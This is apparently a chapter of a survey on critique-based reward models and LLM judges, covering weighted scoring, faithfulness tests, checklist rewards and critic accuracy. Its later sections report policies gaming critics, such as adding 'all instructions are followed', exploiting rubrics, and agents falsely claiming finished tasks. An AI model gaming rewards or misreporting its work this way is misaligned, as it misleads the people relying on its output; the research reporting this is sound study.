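The most transparent design has the critic score each dimension and combines the scores with fixed weights. Suppose a critic scores the Eiffel Tower answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, correctness and style, and the developer weights these at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Answer A scores 2, 5 and 3, so its total is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.7.

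| | Instruction following | Correctness | Style | Total, weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.33 |
| Answer B | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Equal weights reverse the choice, although the critique of each answer is the same. With these scores, answer A always wins if correctness has more than 50% of the total weight, and answer B always wins if correctness has less than 40%. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining weight is divided.

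Small errors by the critic also matter. With the first set of weights, answer A leads by only 0.2. If the critic had given it 1 instead of 2 for instruction following, its total would be 3.4 and answer B would win.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) argues that factual correctness must outweigh secondary matters such as stylistic clarity. Giving correctness a large weight helps but can't guarantee this, because in a sum, high scores on other dimensions can always offset some loss of correctness. A developer could prevent that by capping the total at the correctness score. Answer B would then score 2 under either set of weights.

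*Rubrics as Rewards* mentions three ways to express weights: labels of importance, explicit numbers and learned values. To learn them, a developer can reuse the Bradley–Terry model. The differences between answer A's scores and answer B's are −3, 3 and −2, so the model's probability that people prefer answer A is

σ(−3w₁ + 3w₂ − 2w₃)

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights of instruction following, correctness and style. With equal weights of 1/3, this is 0.34. If the label favours answer A, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.14, 0.53 and 0.20, and the probability rises to 0.69.

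If the label favoured answer B, the same calculation would lower the weight of correctness. Learned weights reproduce the raters' priorities. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that factual errors lowered people's overall scores only slightly. A developer who wants to give correctness more weight than raters do will have to set that weight by hand.

A single set of weights is also unlikely to suit every prompt. Style should count for more in a poem than in an answer that gives a date. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes generative reward models that choose the dimensions and weights for each case, for example by giving the logic of a program more weight than its comments. But a critic that has already seen the answers could pick weights to suit the one it favours.

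Choosing the criteria from the prompt alone would prevent this. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do so in *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, although their stated reason is to reduce computation. They too describe a preference as a weighted sum of judgements on separate criteria, and they admit that the weights are "largely determined heuristically".

In one trial, researchers combined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's judgements on up to nine criteria. Using more criteria raised accuracy, by 11.63% on reasoning tasks. Some of this gain may come simply from averaging more judgements, as in CLoud. When the researchers then trained the model on its own criterion-by-criterion judgements, accuracy fell because mistakes early in the text led to more mistakes later.

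To solve this, they train the model to put the most decisive criteria first, meaning those on which the two answers' scores differ most. This rule doesn't decide between the Eiffel Tower answers, because their scores differ by 3 points on both instruction following and correctness, and the two criteria favour different answers.

Keeping scores and weights separate lets a developer try new weights without running the critic again. *MetaRubric* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model decide whether an answer meets each criterion and cite evidence, with the aim of adapting the weights.

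### What each design costs and what a reader can check

| Design | Needs a stronger model? | Work at scoring time | What a reader can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended critique | Usually, for every answer | One critique by a separate critic, then a score | The critique |
| CLoud | During training | One critique, then a score | The critique |
| Critic-RM | No, but needs preference labels | One critique, then a score | The critique |
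| Generative model with a verdict | Not if labels are available | One critique per comparison, often a long one | The critique and the verdict, sometimes the criteria |
| Weighted dimensions | Only if the available critic is too weak | A score for each dimension, with or without comments | The dimension scores, the weights and the sum |

None of these designs lets a reader follow the whole path from critique to score. In the first three, a neural network converts the text into a number. The weighted sum is easy to check, but the critic still assigns the 2 for answer B's correctness, and the comment beside it may not be the real basis for that score.

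### Does changing the critique change the score?

The most direct test is to keep the answer fixed and replace its critique. If c is the original critique and c′ the replacement, the effect of the critique is

r(x, y, c) − r(x, y, c′)

For answer B, c could be "The year is wrong" and c′ could be "The date is correct". If the reward model gives the same score with either critique, the score doesn't depend on what the critique says about the date.

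The opposite test changes the answer and keeps the critique. A researcher could correct 1899 to 1889 in answer B but keep the critique's claim that the year is wrong. If the score doesn't change, the reward model is relying on the critique alone, and any mistake by the critic will carry over into training. A good reward model's score should change in both tests, so that the model uses the critic's knowledge but can sometimes score against the critique.

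Swapping the critique for another by the same critic, of similar length and tone, is better than deleting it. Deletion is simpler but harder to interpret, because a reward model that has always seen critiques might score badly without one just because the input is unfamiliar.

Critiques affect the score in designs with a reward head. Ankner and colleagues' model selected worse answers when its reward head was trained on the teacher's critiques but scored answers using the model's own. The win rate of the selected answers fell by 3.31 points for the smaller model and 1.56 for the larger. If the scores did not depend on the critiques, this mismatch should not have lowered the win rate.

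*MM-RLHF* reports a test similar to the swap test. Its reward model scored 170 pairs of answers, first with its own critiques and then with human annotators' comments. The table also includes a reward model trained without critiques.

| Critique | Pairs ranked correctly | Prompts with every pair ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% |
| The model's own | 85% | 67% |
| Human comments | 93% | 87% |

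Only the critique changes between the second and third rows, so the score depends on it. But the improvement probably overstates the value of human insight, because the comments explain the same human annotations that supplied the correct rankings and so may reveal the correct ranking. The effect also varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 71% to 100% on short answers but only from 66% to 69% on safety.

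Whether a generative reward model's critique can influence its verdict depends on which the model writes first. Most language models write one word at a time, so a critique that comes after the verdict can't have influenced it. A critique that comes first might have, but the model could also have settled on a verdict before writing the critique. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it is consistent with the conclusion and causally influences it.

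Several studies outside reward modelling suggest that it is much easier to make a model's stated reasons consistent with its verdict than to make them influence it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked seven language models to decide legal questions and name the statute or precedent behind each decision. The models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of cases. When the researchers replaced the correct statute or precedent with an unrelated one, the verdict changed in at most 21.7% of cases on one benchmark and in 30% to 76.7% on the others. Similarly, a critic could mention the date in answer B without basing its verdict on it.

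*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found both kinds of behaviour in one model. The researchers gave fact-checking tasks to LLaDA, a general-purpose language model. LLaDA can fill in the words of a text in any order, so they could fix the verdict before it wrote the justification. When they forced a wrong verdict, the model still wrote a justification for the right one 44% of the time. When they fixed the justification first, its quality strongly affected the verdict. Without intervention, however, LLaDA usually settled on its verdict within the first few steps.

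Rewarding only correct verdicts may make the problem slightly worse. *CRoS* (2026) added hints to questions and checked whether models that followed a hint acknowledged it in their reasoning. The base model did so 20.2% of the time, and a model trained only on the correctness of its answers did so 18.8% of the time. A training method that also took the reasoning into account raised the figure to 34.0%. These models were solving problems rather than judging answers, but most generative reward models are trained with the same kind of outcome reward.

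### Do irrelevant labels change a judge's verdict?

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) added irrelevant information instead of changing the critique, and checked whether a judge's verdicts and explanations changed. A judge that relies on the texts alone should be unaffected.

Five open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) each made 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, and they differed only in wording. Two people checked 100 pairs and judged 94 and 92 of them to be ties. The researchers showed the models the pairs in four ways: without labels, with one summary labeled as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older method, with those labels swapped, and with meaningless badges.

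The simplest prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. This table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge preferred summary 1. No judge declared a tie, although the prompt allowed one.

| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless badges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
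| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Labels had a very large effect, but apparently not because of what they meant. If a judge favoured summaries marked as a language model's work, it should have switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped, but none did. Perhaps the mere presence of labels made the judges favour the first position, but the researchers report that they randomised the order. The paper describes the results with swapped labels as "strong anchoring" in one place and "negligible anchoring" in another.

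A second prompt told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Without labels, they now declared ties in 71% to 84% of comparisons, much closer to the human annotators. With original or swapped labels, ties fell to between 7% and 22%, and the judges again mostly chose summary 1, so naming the criteria didn't stop the labels from influencing them. However, the printed prompt puts the verdict before the explanation and doesn't require notes on each criterion, so it barely tests whether reasoning about criteria helps.

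In the third method, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them. It can't change these notes later. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and adds up the scores. Judges using this method declared ties in 82% to 94% of comparisons, whatever labels they saw.

The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text. This moved 4% to 11% of the simple judges' verdicts towards the padded summary, and 9% to 14% when the prompt named the criteria. With Proof-Before-Preference, the shift was at most 2%. Making one summary sound more confident had similar effects.

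This is a good argument for having a critic write down its evidence before scoring. But nearly all the pairs were ties, and a method that almost always outputs a tie will look stable on them. Such pairs can't show whether Proof-Before-Preference would detect that only one of two answers has the right date. The paper also gives no confidence intervals and covers only summaries.

The paper's results on explanations are harder to trust. It reports that labels changed a judge's explanation by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. By the paper's formula, the two explanations would need a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower. That is very unusual for two short texts about the same summaries, so the figure may measure something else.

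The study's definition of faithfulness also fits reward models poorly. Under that definition, an explanation is faithful if it adds no information about the verdict once the texts are known. In CLoud and Critic-RM, however, the critique is supposed to influence the score. If two different critiques of the same answer led to different scores, the definition would count this as a failure, even though the design is working as intended. The study shows that irrelevant cues can sway a judge, but only a test that changes the critique can show whether the score depends on the critique.

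### What developers report

Some developers already train policies with critics of this kind. According to the website for Kimi, a family of models by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 was trained in 2025 partly on mathematics and competition programming tasks, where the results could be checked. For tasks such as writing a research report, the model acted as its own critic and assessed its answers against a list of criteria.

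Moonshot also used the tasks with checkable results to keep improving the critic during training. This assumes that learning to judge mathematics and code makes a model better at judging reports, which seems plausible for logical errors but less so for style. Self-criticism is also weak at catching factual errors. If a model has learned the wrong completion date for the Eiffel Tower, such as 1899, it will probably give that date in its answer and then approve it in its critique.

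In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report on training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the online retailer Shopee describes using a separate critic. The critic is a generative reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Shopee trained it on the general preference data from RM-R1 and 19,000 examples of online retail tasks, such as rewriting product titles. It reasons about two answers, then outputs A, B or a tie.

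When a reference answer is available, the policy receives a reward of 1 if the critic judges its answer at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise. The critique affects training only through this one bit. An answer that barely matches the reference gets the same reward as one that is far better, so this reward does little to improve the policy beyond the quality of the reference answers.

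## Can a critic tell whether an instruction was followed?

Critics usually recognise when an answer meets a requirement, but they often overlook the requirements it breaks.

Instruction following is easier to divide into parts than correctness or style, because the prompt states the requirements. Someone who asks for a date in under 50 words has set two requirements, and a critic can mark each one as met or unmet. The completed checklist shows where an answer lost points.

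### Turning a prompt into a score

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well critics check requirements, which it sorts into eight types. Programs can check many requirements in three of these types: required words, counts and format. Tone, intended audience and the kind of text the user wants require judgement. Some requirements need both a program and judgement. For example, if every title must have eight characters, a language model can find the titles and a program can count the characters.

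Suppose the prompt about the Eiffel Tower had been: "Explain to an eight-year-old when and why Paris built the Eiffel Tower. Use no more than 50 words and include the phrase 'world's fair'." One answer, in rather formal language, is:

> Gustave Eiffel's company completed the tower in 1889 as the entrance to the Exposition Universelle, a world's fair marking the centenary of the French Revolution.

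The answer has 26 words, and few of them are suitable for a child. The table gives invented weights and scores, all from 0 to 100. When a program can check a requirement, the combined score is the average of the program's result and the critic's score.

| Requirement | Weight | Critic | Program | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says when | 100 | 100 | – | 100 |
| Says why | 100 | 90 | – | 90 |
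| Has at most 50 words | 80 | 60 | 100 | 80 |
| Contains "world's fair" | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Suits an eight-year-old | 100 | 20 | – | 20 |

The weighted average is (100 × 100 + 100 × 90 + 80 × 80 + 60 × 100 + 100 × 20) / 440, or 75.9. A simpler rule would count the requirements met, which gives four out of five. A strict rule would give no points unless the answer met all five.

A simply worded answer that runs to 54 words also meets four of the five requirements, so the simpler rules can't separate it from the formal answer. If the critic gives it 90 for suiting a child and again guesses 60 for length, its weighted average is 82.7, and it wins. But the program can count words exactly, and if it alone decided the length requirement, the formal answer would win by 79.5 to 77.3.

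### Training on checklists

This weighted average follows Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), the method Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) present in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*.

A language model can turn a prompt directly into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, but the result may do little more than repeat the prompt. RLCF first has four small models answer the prompt. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then lists the ways such answers could fail and gives each item a weight. When the researchers compared the two methods on 50 prompts, they preferred the lists based on sample answers 56% of the time and the direct ones 38%. Items in the sample-based lists were also more likely to test only one thing.

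The 72-billion-parameter model also acts as the critic. It scores each item 25 times, and the researchers average the scores. If it is confident that code can check the item exactly, it also writes a program to do so. In one example, the prompt asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and a program checks whether the text is in Spanish. The program gave full marks both to a good translation and to a jumble of fragments in several languages, but the critic gave the jumble 0. Averaging the program's score with the critic's therefore reduces the influence of bad programs, but also of good ones.

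The policy generates two answers to each prompt, and the checklist score, rather than a human label, determines which is preferred. Viswanathan and colleagues keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one checklist item and train on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as percentages. FollowBench figures are the share of answers that meet every requirement, and InFoBench figures are the share of individual requirements met. Arena-Hard measures how often the policy's answers to general requests beat GPT-4's.

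| Source of the preference labels | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 |
| Same critic without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 |
| Skywork, a scalar reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 |
| RLCF | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 |

The second row is the most informative because it shows that the same critic without a checklist made the policy slightly worse, even though it also scored each answer 25 times. Programs explain only part of the difference, because RLCF without them still reached 73.8% on FollowBench.

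The paper's title is an overstatement, however. Skywork did slightly better than RLCF on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, another test of general requests. On AlpacaEval, Skywork raised the win rate from 33.5% to 44.8%, while RLCF raised it only to 36.2%. Checklists seem most useful when a prompt contains explicit requirements.

The programs' contribution is also unclear. On FollowBench's format requirements, which ought to suit programs best, RLCF scored lower with them (64.0%) than without (68.7%), but on content requirements it scored higher with them (66.4%) than without (55.2%). Some of this may be noise, since each category covers only part of the benchmark.

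Checklist scores were less accurate than Skywork at picking the preferred answer on RewardBench, with 80.7% against 89.9% on Chat Hard. But training on them produced a policy that followed instructions better, so a reward's accuracy at picking preferred answers is an imperfect guide to its value in training.

Scoring the answers with this method took 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time to 40 hours and kept most of the gain.

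### Agreement with human annotators

Accuracy is a misleading measure of these critics, because most answers meet most requirements. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, human annotators marked 555 of 653 requirements as met and the rest as partly met or unmet. A critic that always answered "met" would be right 85.0% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate of the seven models tested, was right 85.8% of the time. GPT-5.2's highest accuracy was 80.9%.

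The F1 score is more informative. For unmet requirements, it combines the share of the critic's complaints that are justified with the share of real failures that the critic catches, and it is high only if both are high. *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 separately for met and unmet requirements. The table averages its results over three sets of human-labelled answers, with every critic marking the whole checklist at once. The first row is calculated from the numbers of met and unmet labels.

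| Critic | F1, met requirements | F1, unmet requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 0.866 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.886 | 0.344 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.908 | 0.571 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.926 | 0.735 |
| IF-CRITIC | 0.935 | 0.777 |

The critics perform similarly on met requirements, where even the useless one does well, but very differently on unmet ones. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is also the critic in RLCF, does little better than 0.34 when it sees one requirement at a time. Its scores can still improve a policy, probably because RLCF only has to rank two answers. A critic that is too lenient to call a requirement unmet may still give the worse answer a lower score, and averaging 25 scores makes small differences easier to detect.

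IF-CRITIC is a 14-billion-parameter model that writes a short explanation and a verdict for each requirement. It was trained on critiques by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, after two other models had checked them and programs had supplied the correct lengths. Training with rewards from IF-CRITIC raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the first turn of the Multi-IF benchmark from 76.1% to 81.9%, while rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model, lowered it to 75.3%. Programs mark Multi-IF without relying on any critic's opinion, so this is good evidence that a better critic produces a better policy. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) likewise found a strong correlation between critics' results on its tests and how useful they were afterwards.

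Wen and colleagues also compared pairs in which only one answer met every requirement. Skywork-Reward-V2 chose that answer between 57% and 71% of the time, depending on the dataset, which is poor given that guessing would score 50%. IF-CRITIC chose it 88% to 98% of the time, but this figure is inflated because the researchers had removed the pairs it scored as ties.

Training on human marks also helps. He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) had experts write 1,645 conversations, each with a checklist, for the benchmark *AdvancedIF*. They also trained a critic, starting from Llama 4 Maverick, on experts' marks and explanations for other answers. Training raised the critic's F1 against human marks from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. AdvancedIF uses o3-mini for marking, so its scores contain a fair number of errors.

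Human annotators agree with each other more than critics agree with them. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), two experts checked 250 answers against requirements that call for judgement. Their agreement with each other was 0.94, while GPT-4o-mini's agreement with one of them was 0.82.

### Which requirements critics misjudge

Critics are persistently weak at counting. When Wen and colleagues left out the programs that corrected lengths in IF-CRITIC's training data, its average F1 on one dataset fell from 0.840 to 0.789. Programs are also well suited to checking spelling requirements. For example, one prompt in Lee and colleagues' benchmark asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the answer includes "A fox hops near a lone tree," a mistake that a one-line program would catch.

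Partly met requirements are even harder to judge. Most critics in that benchmark marked them as met more often than as partly met. In an example from *AdvancedIF*, the user wants the names of hiking trails to be bold, italic and underlined, but the answer only makes them bold. The human expert marked the requirement as unmet, but a lenient critic might pass it.

*RubricEval* (2026) found five kinds of requirement that most critics misjudge: format structure, the role or persona to adopt, the scope of the topic, general demands for quality, and completion of the task. A program could often check structure instead. The other four are hard to judge because the requirements are vague, and people may disagree about, for example, whether an answer stays in character.

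Critics also give inconsistent answers. Lee and colleagues asked each critic the same question five times, with some randomness in its output. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers without reasoning differed at least once on 2.9% of requirements, and Llama 3.2 3B's on 35.4%. Reasoning made the critics better at telling the three labels apart, but it raised Claude Haiku's rate of inconsistency to 14.1%.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), critics judging coding agents agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had damaged its working environment, but struggled with instruction following, which required them to trace the combined effect of many actions through a long log.

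### Judging what an agent did

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) studied this problem in agents that operate a computer by clicking, typing and running commands. Human annotators labelled 1,019 runs as successes or failures, then rated how well the actions in each successful run served the user's intent, which the paper calls alignment. An agent that did only what the task required received 1, and one that strayed slightly, for instance by clicking an advertisement, received 0.5.

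Critics gave the top alignment rating almost regardless of what the agent had done. Because 380 of the 439 runs deserved that rating, the researchers averaged the share of those runs that a critic gave the top rating and the share of flawed runs that it marked down. A critic that always gave the top rating would score 50%. The best one, GPT-5.5, scored 58.7%. If it gave the top rating to 95% of the deserving runs, for example, it would have marked down only about 22% of the flawed ones.

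These ratings cover successful runs only, but critics were also lenient about failures. In two-thirds of all wrong verdicts, the 27 models tested accepted an unfinished task as complete. The critics seem to have relied heavily on the agents' own accounts. Removing the text of an agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the selection of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. An agent that claims to have finished can therefore mislead a critic even when the critic has the evidence.

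### The letter of the request and its purpose

Another answer to the prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "1889, for a world's fair," meets all five requirements but explains almost nothing. It gives a date and a reason, keeps to the limit, includes the phrase and uses words that a child could understand.

Policies find such shortcuts. In early experiments with RLCF, some policies wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. He et al. saw policies add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to get a favorable judgment from the critic.

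A more accurate critic would catch false claims of this kind, but it can't supply requirements that are missing from the list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a policy before and after training on rubrics, another name for such checklists. Strong critics using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, but equally strong critics without it preferred the original model's. The rubric had rewarded complete coverage more than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors. This result gives the objection empirical support, although the critics without a rubric were also language models, and people might not have shared their preference.

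Policies can exploit requirements even when programs check them. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) addresses this problem. Its corrected training method won 78.1% of comparisons on the benchmark IFBench against an existing method that rewards passing the checks, counting ties as half a win.

One response is to weight the checklist items. RLCF has a model estimate their importance, and Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues propose weights based on variance in *Check Your Work*. But weights only change how much each listed item counts, so they can't make up for a missing one. "1889, for a world's fair" would get full marks under any weights because it satisfies every item on the list.

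Another reply is to add an overall item, as Viswanathan and colleagues do for every checklist. Their item has a weight of 100 and covers whether the answer addresses the request directly, without unnecessary material, and suits the context. In the Eiffel Tower example, this item would have only 100 of the 540 points of weight. The five-word answer could score 0 on it and still average 81.5, beating the formal answer, which would average 78.5 with a 90 on the same item.

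An overall item matters more if an answer that fails it gets no reward. He and colleagues add two items to every list, one against self-praise and similar clutter and one against answers that stop partway. They give a reward of 1 if the answer meets every item and 0 otherwise. The resulting policy met all requirements in 58.1% of AdvancedIF conversations, compared with 53.6% for a policy rewarded for the share of items met. AdvancedIF counts only complete success, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. The policy with partial rewards still did better on instructions carried over from earlier turns (64.4% compared with 56.4%).

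The strict rule also magnifies the effect of the critic's mistakes. If a critic is right about each requirement 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer to a prompt with ten requirements is rewarded only about 60% of the time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a compromise that groups related requirements and counts a group as met only if every requirement in it is met.

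The remaining option is to have people write the checklists. In AdvancedIF, the person who wrote the prompt also wrote the checklist, and so knew what the request was for. Writing checklists by hand is too slow for a large training set, so He and colleagues trained a model on thousands of expert checklists to write the rest. Its checklists matched the experts' with an F1 of 0.79, up from 0.64 before training. The items it misses may well be the ones that depend most on knowing why the user asked.

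## Can a critic tell whether an answer is correct?

A critic can usually tell whether an answer is correct if it could have answered the question itself or has something reliable to check the answer against. Otherwise, it misses many errors and often gives wrong answers good marks.

Correctness differs from instruction following and style because judging it often requires facts that the prompt doesn't contain. People can reasonably disagree about style, but not about the year the Eiffel Tower was finished, and a critic has to know that year or look it up. A critic with the wrong year may still write "All the dates are accurate" as firmly as one with the right year, and confident wording makes people overrate accuracy.

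### Missed errors, invented errors and trivial complaints

A critic misses an error if it accepts the year 1899 in answer B. It invents an error if it objects to the opening date of 15 May 1889 in answer A and says the tower opened on 31 March, the date of the official ceremony. A complaint that answer A leaves out the tower's height would be true but trivial.

If a critic misses an error, the false statement earns full reward, so training doesn't discourage the policy from repeating it. If a critic invents an error, a true statement loses reward, and the policy may learn to be vague, for example by leaving out dates that could be marked wrong. Trivial complaints mostly add noise, but if every complaint lowers the reward, they penalise detailed answers most, and several can outweigh one serious error.

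A short calculation shows how missed and invented errors trade off. Suppose a critic reads one answer at a time and marks it right or wrong. It catches a wrong answer with probability r and rejects a correct one with probability f. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it ranks them properly with probability r(1 − f), reverses them with probability f(1 − r), and otherwise gives both the same mark. If a tie counts as half a success and the critic's mistakes are independent, its label accuracy is

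½ + (r − f)/2

A critic that catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones gets 75% of such pairs right. A stricter critic that catches 90% but rejects 50% gets only 70%. Finding more errors therefore improves the ranking only if false alarms rise by less. This percentage of pairs is also the critic's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on wrong and correct answers.

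### CriticGPT

OpenAI encountered this trade-off in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise Python code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it on two kinds of bug. Contractors inserted the first kind, which were subtle, into ChatGPT's code and described each one. To make these bugs harder to find, the researchers asked the contractors to check that a critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The second kind were bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself and a human rater had already caught. These natural bugs were usually less severe and easier for people to spot.

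Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. On inserted bugs, they preferred critiques by models more than 80% of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

However, the human critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. In one example from the paper, a program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly noticed that the program checked only how the path began, so a folder with a similar name would also pass. But it also complained needlessly that the program opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else.

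Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. To control this trade-off, the researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques and chose among them by predicted quality plus a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus led to longer critiques that caught more real bugs but also invented more. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone and caught about as many real ones.

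CriticGPT also found problems outside code. It critiqued ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", and contractors reviewed the answers in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of such answers by as much only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may be due to persuasion, since the contractors read the critique before deciding.

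On hard competition problems, critiques from an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors decide which of two programs was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the programs.

### Does a critic need to be able to solve the problem?

A later paper, *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), suggests why the critiques did not help on hard problems. The researchers collected 1,200 answers by six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three financial analysts marked each answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear majority. Five of the six models then judged the answers, so the researchers could compare each model's judgments on questions it had answered correctly with its judgments on those it had got wrong.

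They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows kappa for judges asked to pick the correct answer from a pair. The judges had either no reference answer, their own answer as a reference, or a human-written reference.

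| Judge | Reference | All questions | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | Human | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Its own | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

Both judges did much worse on questions they had got wrong themselves. Giving them a human reference answer closed most of the gap, so the main cause seems to be that they lacked the correct answer, rather than that these questions are harder to mark. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the analysts had worked from the same references, which could make their marks and the judges' more alike.

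Working out an answer first helps a critic only if that answer is correct. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.78 when its own answer was correct, but fell from 0.28 to 0.14 when its answer was wrong. Critiques made Ye and colleagues' base models more accurate on reasoning tasks, but this may not hold for problems that the critic can't solve.

The paper's summary states that a weak judge with good references agrees with people more than a strong judge with model-written references. This was true when judges marked single answers. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references scored 0.63, and GPT-4o with its own references scored 0.52. But when judges compared pairs of answers, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Qwen 0.56.

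The problem grows as a policy approaches or surpasses its critic in ability. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves a related limit for evaluating new models. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

### What a reference answer changes

Critics tend to be lenient when they have no reference answer. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) report this in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, based on experiments in three languages. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that the ratings of 12 judges clustered near the top of the scale and varied from run to run.

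Critics often become too strict when they are given a reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that a judge may reject a correct answer because the reference leaves something out. With a reference, critics miss fewer errors but report more that don't exist, though the reference usually prevents more mistakes than it causes.

The reference also has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 reference answers in the mathematics and reasoning sections of MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3. When the researchers gave judges subtly wrong references on questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference and 0.50 with a reference for an unrelated question. GPT-4o answers that people had checked worked about as well as references written by people,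 so a developer can have people verify references instead of writing them.

However, judges don't always follow a wrong reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to mark answers strictly by the reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference matched the judge's own answer to the question.

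These results seem to conflict, perhaps because a judge follows a wrong reference when it is plausible but overrules it when it is absurd. Krumdick and colleagues used plausible wrong solutions to difficult problems. In the second study, the largest drops came from random replacements, such as answering a question about the best goalkeeper with the name of a man who had never played football.

Overruling a wrong reference is useful if the judge is right, but a judge may also reject a correct new answer when the facts have changed since its training. Newer models seem much less prone to this. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, although the paper describes the drops as substantial for all judges. Reasoning also cut Qwen-3-30B's largest loss from 49.3 points to 13.8.

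### Agreement with human experts

Agreement between critics and people is highest when there is an official answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two authors marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant documents. An automatic judge agreed with the human marks 88.3% of the time (a kappa of about 0.74, compared with 0.88 between the two people). The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only 3% of those they rejected. It was often too strict with answers that were true but not specific enough.

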